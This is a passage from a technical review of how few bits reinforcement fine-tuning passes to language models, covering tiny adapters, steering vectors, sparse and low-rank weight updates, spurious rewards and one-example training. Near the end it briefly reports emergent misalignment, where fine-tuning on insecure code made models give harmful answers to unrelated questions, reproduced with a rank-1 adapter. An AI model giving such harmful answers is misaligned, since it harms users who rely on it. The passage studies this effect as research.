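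The search has a further advantage when the goal is accuracy under greedy decoding, because it can score greedy answers directly. GRPO has to train on sampled answers because it needs varied answers to the same problem. On the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy after an average of about 2,000 generated answers, while GRPO used 101,000. The comparison is unfair to GRPO, which was not optimizing greedy accuracy.

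Less information also reaches the adapter in this experiment. The 2,000 answers provide at most 2,000 bits of reward, and the program uses only the number of correct answers in each batch. If each batch had 100 problems, this count would have 101 possible values and carry at most 6.7 bits, so 20 batches would provide at most about 133 bits. GRPO uses the text of the answers to compute its gradient, but this program uses the text only for scoring.

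### Steering vectors

Another way to train few parameters is to leave the weight matrices unchanged and train a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that is added to the output of a layer. The steering vector is the same at every token, whereas the vector that a rank-1 LoRA adapter adds depends on the input.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one such vector per layer by reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Llama-3.1-8B needs 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 parameters, which is far more than TinyLoRA uses but about a twenty-third as many as a rank-1 adapter. The table gives accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems after training on GSM8K, with eight sampled answers per problem.

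| Model | Before training (%) | Steering vectors (%) | LoRA, rank 4 (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

Steering vectors matched full fine-tuning on the instruction-tuned model and trailed it by 5 to 7 points on the other three models. LoRA closed most of that gap. When the same four models were trained on MATH, steering vectors beat full fine-tuning by 6.9 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and trailed it by 1.6 to 5.3 points on the others. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings, so a better-tuned full fine-tuning run might have scored higher.

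The test setup strongly affects the starting score, and therefore the apparent gain. Zeng and colleagues measured 55.7% on GSM8K for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B and 39.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, using simple prompts and greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues, who sampled answers at random and counted only those the model enclosed in a box, measured about 1% for both. Most of Qwen2.5-1.5B's rise from 0.6% to 73.8% therefore reflects learning to answer in the required form.

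A vector at a single layer can account for much of the improvement. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these vectors improved the model. None matched vectors trained at all layers when tokens were sampled randomly, but several did with greedy decoding. This suggests that training every layer helps partly by making the model's choice of tokens less random, which greedy decoding does without training.

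The vectors often worked in related models too. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the plain Qwen2.5-7B 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. However, they made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B perform worse than it did without vectors.

A vector's effect is easiest to see in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because no later layer processes it. One vector there closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training. It mainly raised the probability that an answer would begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of every prompt, without training the model, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Adding "Step" to Llama's prompts also helped, but Llama's last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap.

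Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 16.6 bits, about as much as one 16-bit parameter can hold. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that choice alone produced more than a third of the gain from full training.

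## How small the weight changes of full reinforcement fine-tuning are

Training an adapter with only 13 parameters can be enough, but such a small adapter limits how much the model can change. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, yet several studies report that reinforcement learning still changes the model very little. These studies measure the change in different ways, and an update can be small by one measure and large by another.

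### Four measures of a small update

Let $\Delta W$ be a weight matrix after training minus the same matrix before training. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how far the weights moved. The share of weights changed is the proportion of nonzero entries in $\Delta W$. The rank is the number of independent directions in $\Delta W$. The fourth measure, KL divergence, compares the outputs of the models before and after training instead of their weights.

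Two changes to a square matrix of width 4,096 show how the first three measures come apart.

| Change | Norm | Share of weights changed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to each diagonal entry | 0.064 | 0.024% | 4,096 |
| Add 0.0000156 to every entry | 0.064 | 100% | 1 |

The diagonal and uniform changes have the same norm. The diagonal change alters only one weight in each row but has full rank, because each row acts on a different input. The uniform change alters every weight but has rank 1, because all its rows are identical.

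For KL divergence, suppose that at one point in Natalia's problem the base model gives "half" and "twice" a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence at this token is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

The size of a weight change does not determine this number. The uniform change in the table affects the output only through the sum of the layer's 4,096 inputs, so when that sum is zero, the output stays the same however large the change is.

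### The share of weights that change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, including 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero despite its long training run. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), only 6 to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

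These figures count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. A stricter tolerance lowers some of the figures considerably. In the table, PPO is an older policy gradient method, and PRIME adds rewards for intermediate steps. DPO and KTO train on existing answers labeled good or bad, so they are not reinforcement fine-tuning in the usual sense.

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
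|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 misses real changes in small weights, because small 16-bit numbers can differ by less than that. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which in effect counts any change in the stored number. By this stricter test, 36 to 92% of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, still more than the 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT.

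Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. With PRIME, the second model scored 72.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for the first, and 90.5% of its weights ended up equal to the first model's. The frozen weights evidently did not need training, although identifying them took a full run. The weights that did change are still numerous, since 23% of a model with 7 billion weights is about 1.6 billion, some 500 times the number of parameters in the rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B.

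### Rounding to 16 bits

Many of the weights that appear unchanged did move during training, but by too little for the number format to record. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, its possible values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00006. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a typical rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.02 has to move in the same direction for about 20 steps before its stored value changes.

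Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where these small changes add up, and round it to 16 bits to run the model. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many of the rounded weights changed in GRPO runs on MATH, using five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. After a single step, about 99% of the rounded weights were unchanged, although about 99% of the weights had received a nonzero gradient.

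This contradicts Mukherjee and colleagues, who inferred that 72% of the weights in the PRIME run never received an update. Two other experiments also suggest that rounding left the weights unchanged. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their training entirely in 32 bits. The models performed equally well, and no weights stayed unchanged. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the previously unchanged weights changed.

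Rounding also complicates the comparison with SFT. Reinforcement learning tends to use lower learning rates than SFT because higher ones make it unstable (above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests). A lower rate leaves more stored weights unchanged after rounding, whatever the model learns. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training text. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7%. Their explanation fits the small weight changes in on-policy distillation, but learning rates may also have differed between these runs.

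In some setups, rounding holds back training itself. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) examines programs that round the trained weights before passing them to the copy of the model that writes the answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4 to 0.5% of that copy's weights changed per step. In a run on logic puzzles, the copy stayed almost unchanged for about the first 20 steps while the optimizer kept updating the 32-bit weights.

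Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that rounding cannot be the full explanation, because the changes occur in similar places across training runs. They compared five models that other teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60%, compared with 37 to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the structure of the base model steers reinforcement learning toward particular parts of each matrix. However, a small change is more likely to survive rounding if the weight itself is small, and the same weights are small at the start of every run. Some of the overlap may therefore come from rounding.

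### Rank and the path of training

Measured by rank, the changes are large. Mukherjee and colleagues measured 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank in four models, and Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes for every training method they tried, including SFT. But every direction adds one to the rank, however weak it is. Adding a little random noise to the uniform change in the first table raises its rank from 1 to 4,096, and rounding has a similar effect because it erases a change at scattered positions. A full-rank update can therefore still have a low-rank core that produces most of its effect.

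Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, measured how strong that core is. They split $\Delta W$ into rank-1 parts with the singular value decomposition and divided the strength of the strongest part by the total strength of all parts. This share rose early in training, and rose more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The larger rise with LoRA is partly automatic, because the total is split among at most 64 parts in their rank-64 adapters but can be split among thousands in a full update. They also cite earlier research in which the strongest part of each matrix's change alone recovered most of the trained model's performance.

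Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank 1" in another sense. For each weight matrix, they write the total change after every training step as one long row of numbers and stack the rows. They then look for the single direction $v_1$ that best describes all the rows, which gives the approximation

$$\hat{\theta}_t = \theta_0 + c_t v_1.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting matrix and $c_t$ is a single number for step $t$. Under this approximation, the matrix moves along a straight line through weight space. The direction $v_1$ has as many entries as the matrix and can have full rank when arranged back into a matrix.

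In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, $c_t$ grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices (1 means a perfect fit to a line). Wei and colleagues therefore trained for only the first 15 to 20% of a 500-step GRPO run on MATH, then extrapolated $c_t$ linearly to step 500. The table gives accuracy on MATH in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Full 500-step run | Extended line |
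|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 |

The dominance of one direction is weaker evidence than it seems. In a matrix that Wei and colleagues chose as representative, the first direction accounts for 81% of the variance that the first five directions explain. By calculation, a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction, would give about 84%, and a line would fit its $c_t$ with an $R^2$ of about 0.96.

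The accuracy of the extended models is better evidence, since continuing a random walk would not improve a model. But most of the smallest model's gain came early. The extended line already reached 67.8% at step 100, leaving less than 4 points to gain by step 500. The method also fails if the line is too long for the number of observed steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a line fitted to the first 50 steps gave 84.7% at step 500 but only 22.7% at step 1,000.

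Chen and colleagues disagree that the path is straight. They fitted lines to the first ten saved versions of each model and used them to predict the next five, but the predictions were poor for more than half of the updates. The disagreement may be partly because they computed a new strongest direction for each saved version, which can turn during training, while Wei and colleagues used one fixed direction for the whole path. Chen and colleagues instead train a small network to predict the path. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 24.2% on five mathematics tests after 250 training steps in total, compared with 24.0% after 400 steps of full fine-tuning.

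### Distance from the base model's outputs

*RL's Razor* measures how much fine-tuning changes a model's outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both GRPO and SFT. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models' scores on unrelated tests fell less, and their answers on the new task diverged less from the base model's.

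The KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 for the language models and 0.96 for a small image network. On the image network, three measures of weight change had an $R^2$ of only 0.34 to 0.58. How far a model moves in weight space doesn't determine how much it forgets.

Another experiment separated the effect of the reward from the effect of who wrote the text. On the science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers gave about the same small divergence as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT.

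Suppose rewards are right-or-wrong. Among all models that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model drops the wrong answers and makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor. In Natalia's problem, the base model's pass rate is 0.25, so each correct answer becomes four times as likely. The divergence is then $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits, which is the information in a success at that pass rate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a policy gradient method ends at this closest model, but their proof requires a convex family of models, and neural networks don't form one.

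These 2 bits also differ from bits of storage. If a single 16-bit parameter made the model check its work, and this shifted its answers to 7,500 problems by 2 bits each, the divergence would total 15,000 bits, although the parameter would still hold only 16 bits.

The link between divergence and forgetting is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less divergence and less forgetting with GRPO than with SFT, but the correlation between the two across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52.

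### Changes at a few uncertain tokens

A small average divergence can come from slight changes everywhere or from larger changes in a few places. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found larger changes in a few places. They let three base models solve MATH problems and checked at every token whether a version trained by reinforcement learning would have preferred a different one. One base model had two trained versions, which made four pairs. The trained versions preferred a different token at 1.0 to 4.1% of positions. At nearly all of these, they preferred one of the base model's five most likely tokens, on average about the second. The base model was also less certain at these positions, with an entropy 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

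Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write answers and replaced its token with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most likely token, and correcting every disagreement therefore produces the text the trained model would have written. The result is informative because it took so few corrections. Substituting random plausible tokens at these positions did not help.

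They also tested how large an adapter has to be to hold the change. For each pair, they attached a rank-32 LoRA adapter to the attention layers of the base model and trained it to match the trained model's token probabilities on answers to 100 problems. The adapter had 0.27 to 0.49% as many parameters as the model and matched the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K and on 500 MATH problems for all four pairs. A low-rank adapter can therefore reproduce the accuracy gain even though the original training could change every weight. As with the distilled TinyLoRA adapters, this does not show that the adapter could have learned this from rewards alone.

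### Bits in the update and bits in the rewards

An update that changes few weights can still contain far more bits than the rewards supplied. About 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion weights changed. If the positions of the changed weights were unpredictable, recording them would take 0.58 bits for each weight in the model, or about 390 billion bits. The rewards in that run supplied at most 8.4 million bits, so by the data-processing inequality, almost none of the pattern can be information about the reward function. The rest comes from the base model, the sampled answers and chance.

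A straight path can still need a long description. Wei and colleagues need only one number per matrix to give the model's position on its line, but the line's direction has as many entries as the matrix, and training had to find it. The random directions in an intrinsic-dimension experiment, by contrast, can be regenerated by a program from a seed.

These studies all describe the update that training happened to find, which may be much larger than necessary. Wei and colleagues found that their models lost almost nothing when they discarded everything off the line, and Morris and colleagues obtained much of the gain on GSM8K with 13 parameters. The PRIME run changed 1.6 billion weights, but that is not evidence that the task needed so many.

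The shape of an update also doesn't show how many rewards it took to find. Akgül and colleagues trained another rank-32 adapter without the usual loop of sampling and updating. They sampled 20 answers to each of 150 problems from the base model and kept the 50 problems that had both right and wrong answers. They then trained once on those answers, using the advantages only at uncertain tokens and a KL penalty everywhere else. The 3,000 rewards carry at most 3,000 bits, not counting what the researchers learned by tuning the settings on other problems.

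On six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B trained in this way averaged 47.2%, while two published models trained from the same base with full reinforcement learning averaged 41.0% and 48.5%. The 41.0% average may understate what reinforcement learning achieved, because Akgül and colleagues measured 65.6% on MATH for that model, while Zeng and colleagues, who trained it, reported 78.2%. The new adapter scored 70.6% on MATH.

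## Whether few bits explain large changes in behavior

A few bits of reward can change a model's behavior a lot if they only have to select something the base model already learned to do in pretraining. Selecting a rarer behavior takes more bits. This explanation fits much of the evidence from mathematics. But supervised fine-tuning can also produce broad changes through equally small adapters, and its targets carry far more information than rewards. Low information in the training signal therefore can't be what makes broad changes through small adapters possible.

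### The cost of a rare behavior

In Natalia's problem, the smallest change that makes the model always succeed moves it 2 bits from the base model. The same calculation works for any pass rate $p$. Let $\pi(y)$ be the base model's probability of answer $y$, and let $q$ be the model conditioned on success, which drops the wrong answers and divides the probability of each correct one by $p$. Its KL divergence from the base model is

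$$\sum_{y \text{ correct}} q(y) \log_2 \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} q(y) \log_2 \frac{1}{p} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}.$$

The ratio $q(y)/\pi(y)$ is $1/p$ for every correct answer, whatever its length. Any other model that always succeeds is further from the base model than $q$ is, by exactly its divergence from $q$.

| Pass rate | Bits to select success | Average samples until the first success |
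|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 1,000,000 |

A behavior that takes $b$ bits to select appears about once in $2^b$ samples, so the number of samples needed to find it grows exponentially with $b$. Twenty bits are easy to store, but finding a behavior that takes twenty bits to select requires about a million samples.

### What 208 bits can select

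The adapter with 13 parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. At a pass rate of 76%, conditioning on success takes 0.40 bits per problem, or about 3,000 bits for the 7,500 training problems if each is counted separately.

This total comes from imagining a search that samples one answer to every problem from the base model and repeats until all 7,500 answers in a set are correct. Each set has a probability of $0.76^{7500} \approx 2^{-2970}$ of being perfect, so writing down the position of the first perfect set takes about 2,970 bits. The total would be higher if pass rates differed between problems. If the model always solved 76% of them and had a pass rate of 0.01 on the rest, the total would be about 12,000 bits.

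The adapter stopped at 91%, which is cheaper. Raising a pass rate from $p$ to $a$ takes at least

$$a \log_2 \frac{a}{p} + (1-a) \log_2 \frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

bits per problem. For 76% and 91% this is 0.11 bits, or about 820 bits in all, four times what the adapter can hold. With only 208 bits to spend on individual problems, selection could raise the training pass rate to about 84%, and none of that gain would carry over to new problems. The adapter must therefore apply a rule that many problems share, such as writing longer solutions. It stores the rule once, and the rule shifts the answers to every problem.

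This calculation depends on the starting accuracy, which is uncertain. The other table of results for the same adapter size gives 88.2% accuracy for the untrained model and 91.8% for the trained one. That rise would take only about 75 bits over 7,500 problems, so the bit count alone would no longer show that the model had learned a rule. Better performance on problems outside the training set would still require a rule, because a list of selected answers wouldn't help with those.

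### Training on successes alone

If reinforcement learning only conditioned on success, one could get the same result by sampling answers from the model and running SFT on the correct ones, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on identical prompts. GRPO reached 77.8% on the main test set, 10.9 points more than a tuned version of the simpler method (uncertainty range 6.7 to 15.1 points). Repeating the rejection sampling reduced the gap to 7.7 points, though that comparison was added after the first results were known. On problems unlike the training set, the gap was about 3 points and could be due to chance.

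Morris and colleagues did not run this control when they compared GRPO with SFT at 13 parameters. The control suggests that SFT's low score in that comparison came only partly from unfamiliar text. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards, and it samples again after every update. Conditioning on success gives the smallest change that would produce a perfect model, but it doesn't describe how a policy gradient method reaches a good one.

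### Whether the base model could already do it

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model can't. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with a pass rate of 0.0027 on a problem has an even chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 can detect behaviors that take about 8.5 bits to select.

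"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared published models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Distillation from a stronger model raised the pass rate at every number of attempts.

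A model can reach a correct number by luck, and more attempts give it more chances. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, those with pass rates below 5%. The base model reached the correct answer on 25 of these and had at least one valid solution for 24. The trained model also reached the correct answer on 25, with valid solutions for 23. The curves had the same shape on programming problems, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test.

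Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers were among those the base model was most likely to write, but the test covered only two problems. Their strongest claim, that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, is hard to refute in principle because every text has some probability under the base model. As they point out, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. The claim is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts.

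*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position for training on a planned sequence of problems. The arithmetic of selection allows for this. A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 answers takes about 100,000 samples to find. If easier problems let the model learn it in five steps, each appearing in one answer in ten, about 50 samples are enough. Both routes select 16.6 bits, but only the second fits into an ordinary training run. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a model well beyond the base model's pass@256 through selection alone.

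### Decisions at a small share of tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices that account for the difference between a trained model and its untrained version. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers per problem. In the main test, the untrained model sampled its tokens at random, except that it took the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. Recovering the trained model's score this way was not guaranteed, as it had been in a similar test by Akgül and colleagues, where both models always chose the most likely token.

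| How the answers were written | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0 |
| Untrained model, first word "Alright" | 13.2 |
| The same, with its own most likely token wherever the models differ | 14.7 |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

Borrowing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. A single opening word, which the trained model nearly always uses, recovered 35%. This part of the improvement amounts to selecting one word, which takes at most about 17 bits to specify.

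The other borrowed tokens follow no simple rule. In the successful answers to problems that the untrained model never solved, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary rewording. Words and prefixes associated with reflection, such as "Wait", made up only 2.6%. When Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model often does, its accuracy fell to 4.5%.

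This complicates the idea that a small adapter just makes answers longer. Answers that borrowed about 250 tokens each from the trained model averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the untrained model's 3,248, but inserting pauses by rule made results worse. No small adapter could store where such tokens belong in problems it has never seen, so it must adjust something in the frozen network that already tracks how the solution is going.

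Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the trained model with a sharpened version of the base model's distribution, in which probable answers become more probable. On 500 MATH problems, this recovered 18 to 27% of the trained model's gain for three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain. The base model's probabilities therefore don't identify the right answers on hard problems, and the rewards supply something those probabilities lack.

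The mixed answers also weaken one of Yue's conclusions. After 256 attempts, the trained model had solved 61.4% of the problems, the untrained model 61.6% and the mixture 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the untrained model could be. A trained model's narrower coverage may come from its loss of variety, while its individual choices remain useful. Luck probably accounts for part of all three figures, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a program guessing at random would solve 23% of the problems in 256 attempts.

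### Training on one problem

If rewards mainly select a behavior shared across problems, the number of different problems should matter little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem, copied 128 times per batch with eight answers per copy. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

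Another of their examples is a question about the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The dataset's answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model wrote 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its answers and 12.8 in 6.3%.

Over 1,860 steps of 1,024 answers each, the run produced about 1.9 million rewards, or 1.9 million bits at one bit per episode. But the only unknown in this reward function is which number it accepts. A learner that knows how often the base model writes each number gains $\log_2(1/0.063) \approx 4$ bits from learning that 12.8 is correct. After that, each reward can be predicted from the answer and adds no new information, though the updates can keep strengthening the kind of working that leads to 12.8.

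Wang and colleagues then changed the parts of the training rule and the accepted answer. One part of the rule, the entropy term, pushes the model to spread its probability more evenly over possible tokens and does not use the reward.

| Training on the sail problem | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 |
| Every part of the training rule switched off | 39.8 |
| Complete training rule, accepted answer 12.8 | 74.8 |
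| Complete training rule, accepted answer 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Complete training rule, accepted answer 4 | 57.0 |
| Complete training rule, accepted answer 929725 | 64.4 |
| Rewards only, accepted answer 12.8 | 71.8 |
| Entropy term only | 63.4 |

The entropy term alone produced about 70% of the full gain, and so did training with 929725 as the accepted answer, which the model never gave. Rewards alone also produced most of the gain, so the two effects overlap. Misleading rewards were harmful, since the model did worse when the accepted answer was 4, which it sometimes wrote, than with no usable reward. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each test, which probably explains why a run with everything switched off scored 39.8%.

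Test scores also kept rising after the model had mastered its one training problem. Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, so later rewards carried little information. The average score on six mathematics tests still rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Without the entropy term, scores improved little after step 150, so most of this late gain did not come from rewards.

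Some of the improvement is in how the model writes its answers. In one printed example, the untrained model repeated a meaningless word instead of solving the problem. Wei and colleagues measured 48.2% on MATH for the same untrained model, 12 points above the starting score here. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to correct formatting, both with one problem and with the full set, though the model also learned something beyond formatting from the sail problem. That problem had a much smaller effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose score rose from 40.8% to 45.8%, compared with 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems.

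Training on one problem helped in other subjects too. After training on the geometry problem, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 55.8% on the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 48.0% before training and 51.6% after training on 7,500 MATH problems. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from one carefully chosen mathematics problem. Such training could strengthen a general habit of working through a question, since a single mathematics problem seems unlikely to teach much biology.

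### Rewards without information

Coin-toss rewards are a harder test of the selection view, because they cannot select anything. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that these rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH nearly as much as correct rewards did. Other uninformative or misleading signals also raised the score. In the first version of the paper, rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 13.8 points, and rewarding a wrong answer raised it by 24.1, slightly more than coin tosses did.

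"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" traces part of the accuracy gain from uninformative rewards to a habit of the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing program code that is never run. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to more than 90%, although the rewards did not favor them.

Clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability, can produce this drift. *Reasoning or Memorization?* works through an example with a limit of 20%, in which a token starts at a probability of 0.85 and random rewards push it up and down equally often. If the probability falls below 0.68, clipping cancels further downward pushes, and only the upward ones remain. Clipping would cancel upward pushes only above 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the token becomes more likely on average. For a token at 0.5, the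 limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects balance. Likely tokens therefore gain probability at the expense of others, even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Researchers dispute the size of this effect, and *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations, one of which is that the effect is too small to matter.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes the gains to test problems that the model saw in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete truncated MATH problems and answer 53.6% of them correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, published after the model, it answered 2% of the truncated problems. Much of the apparent gain on MATH also came from a poor starting point. Before reinforcement learning, the model did badly when its prompt followed the official conversation format, and the training mostly restored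 the accuracy it already had without that format.

Prompts alone can have an effect of the same size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt described as spurious, and so presumably unrelated to mathematics, raised the same model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores and found discrepancies. A gain measured from an unusually low baseline exaggerates the effect of training.

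Only correct rewards worked steadily on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B past the best of 16 answers from the untrained model, so its typical answer became better than one it had previously produced about once in 16 tries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not get that far. The answers had many decimal places, and the model almost never got one exactly right, so Wu and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a graded score for closeness, which can carry more than one bit. The clearest evidence that correct rewards matter therefore comes from an experiment that does not quite test one-bit rewards.

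### Large changes from supervised training

The selection view suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens what a model can already do, whereas SFT overwrites it. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the same school mathematics problems, starting from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, trained on the model's own answers, and SFT trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

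| Test | Before training | GRPO, one pass | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

GRPO did less damage than SFT on most tests, and its outputs diverged from the base model's more slowly and less far. But the model trained with GRPO still lost 21 points on following instructions while gaining only 5 in mathematics. The learning rate was about 50 times as high for SFT, because each method worked poorly at the other's rate. Rajani and colleagues call this an important confound, and it could account for much of the difference in divergence.

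A stronger objection comes from supervised training of very small adapters. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in early 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. Later that year Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. These findings concern the models' answers to test questions and don't establish that the models have acquired a goal.

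Each training example supplied a target at every token, which is far more information than a right-or-wrong reward provides. A tiny adapter was still enough to change behavior broadly, so this effect does not require a low-information signal. It is also not unusual for supervised fine-tuning to need few parameters. RoBERTa-Large, for example, learned to recognize paraphrases with 207 trainable parameters.

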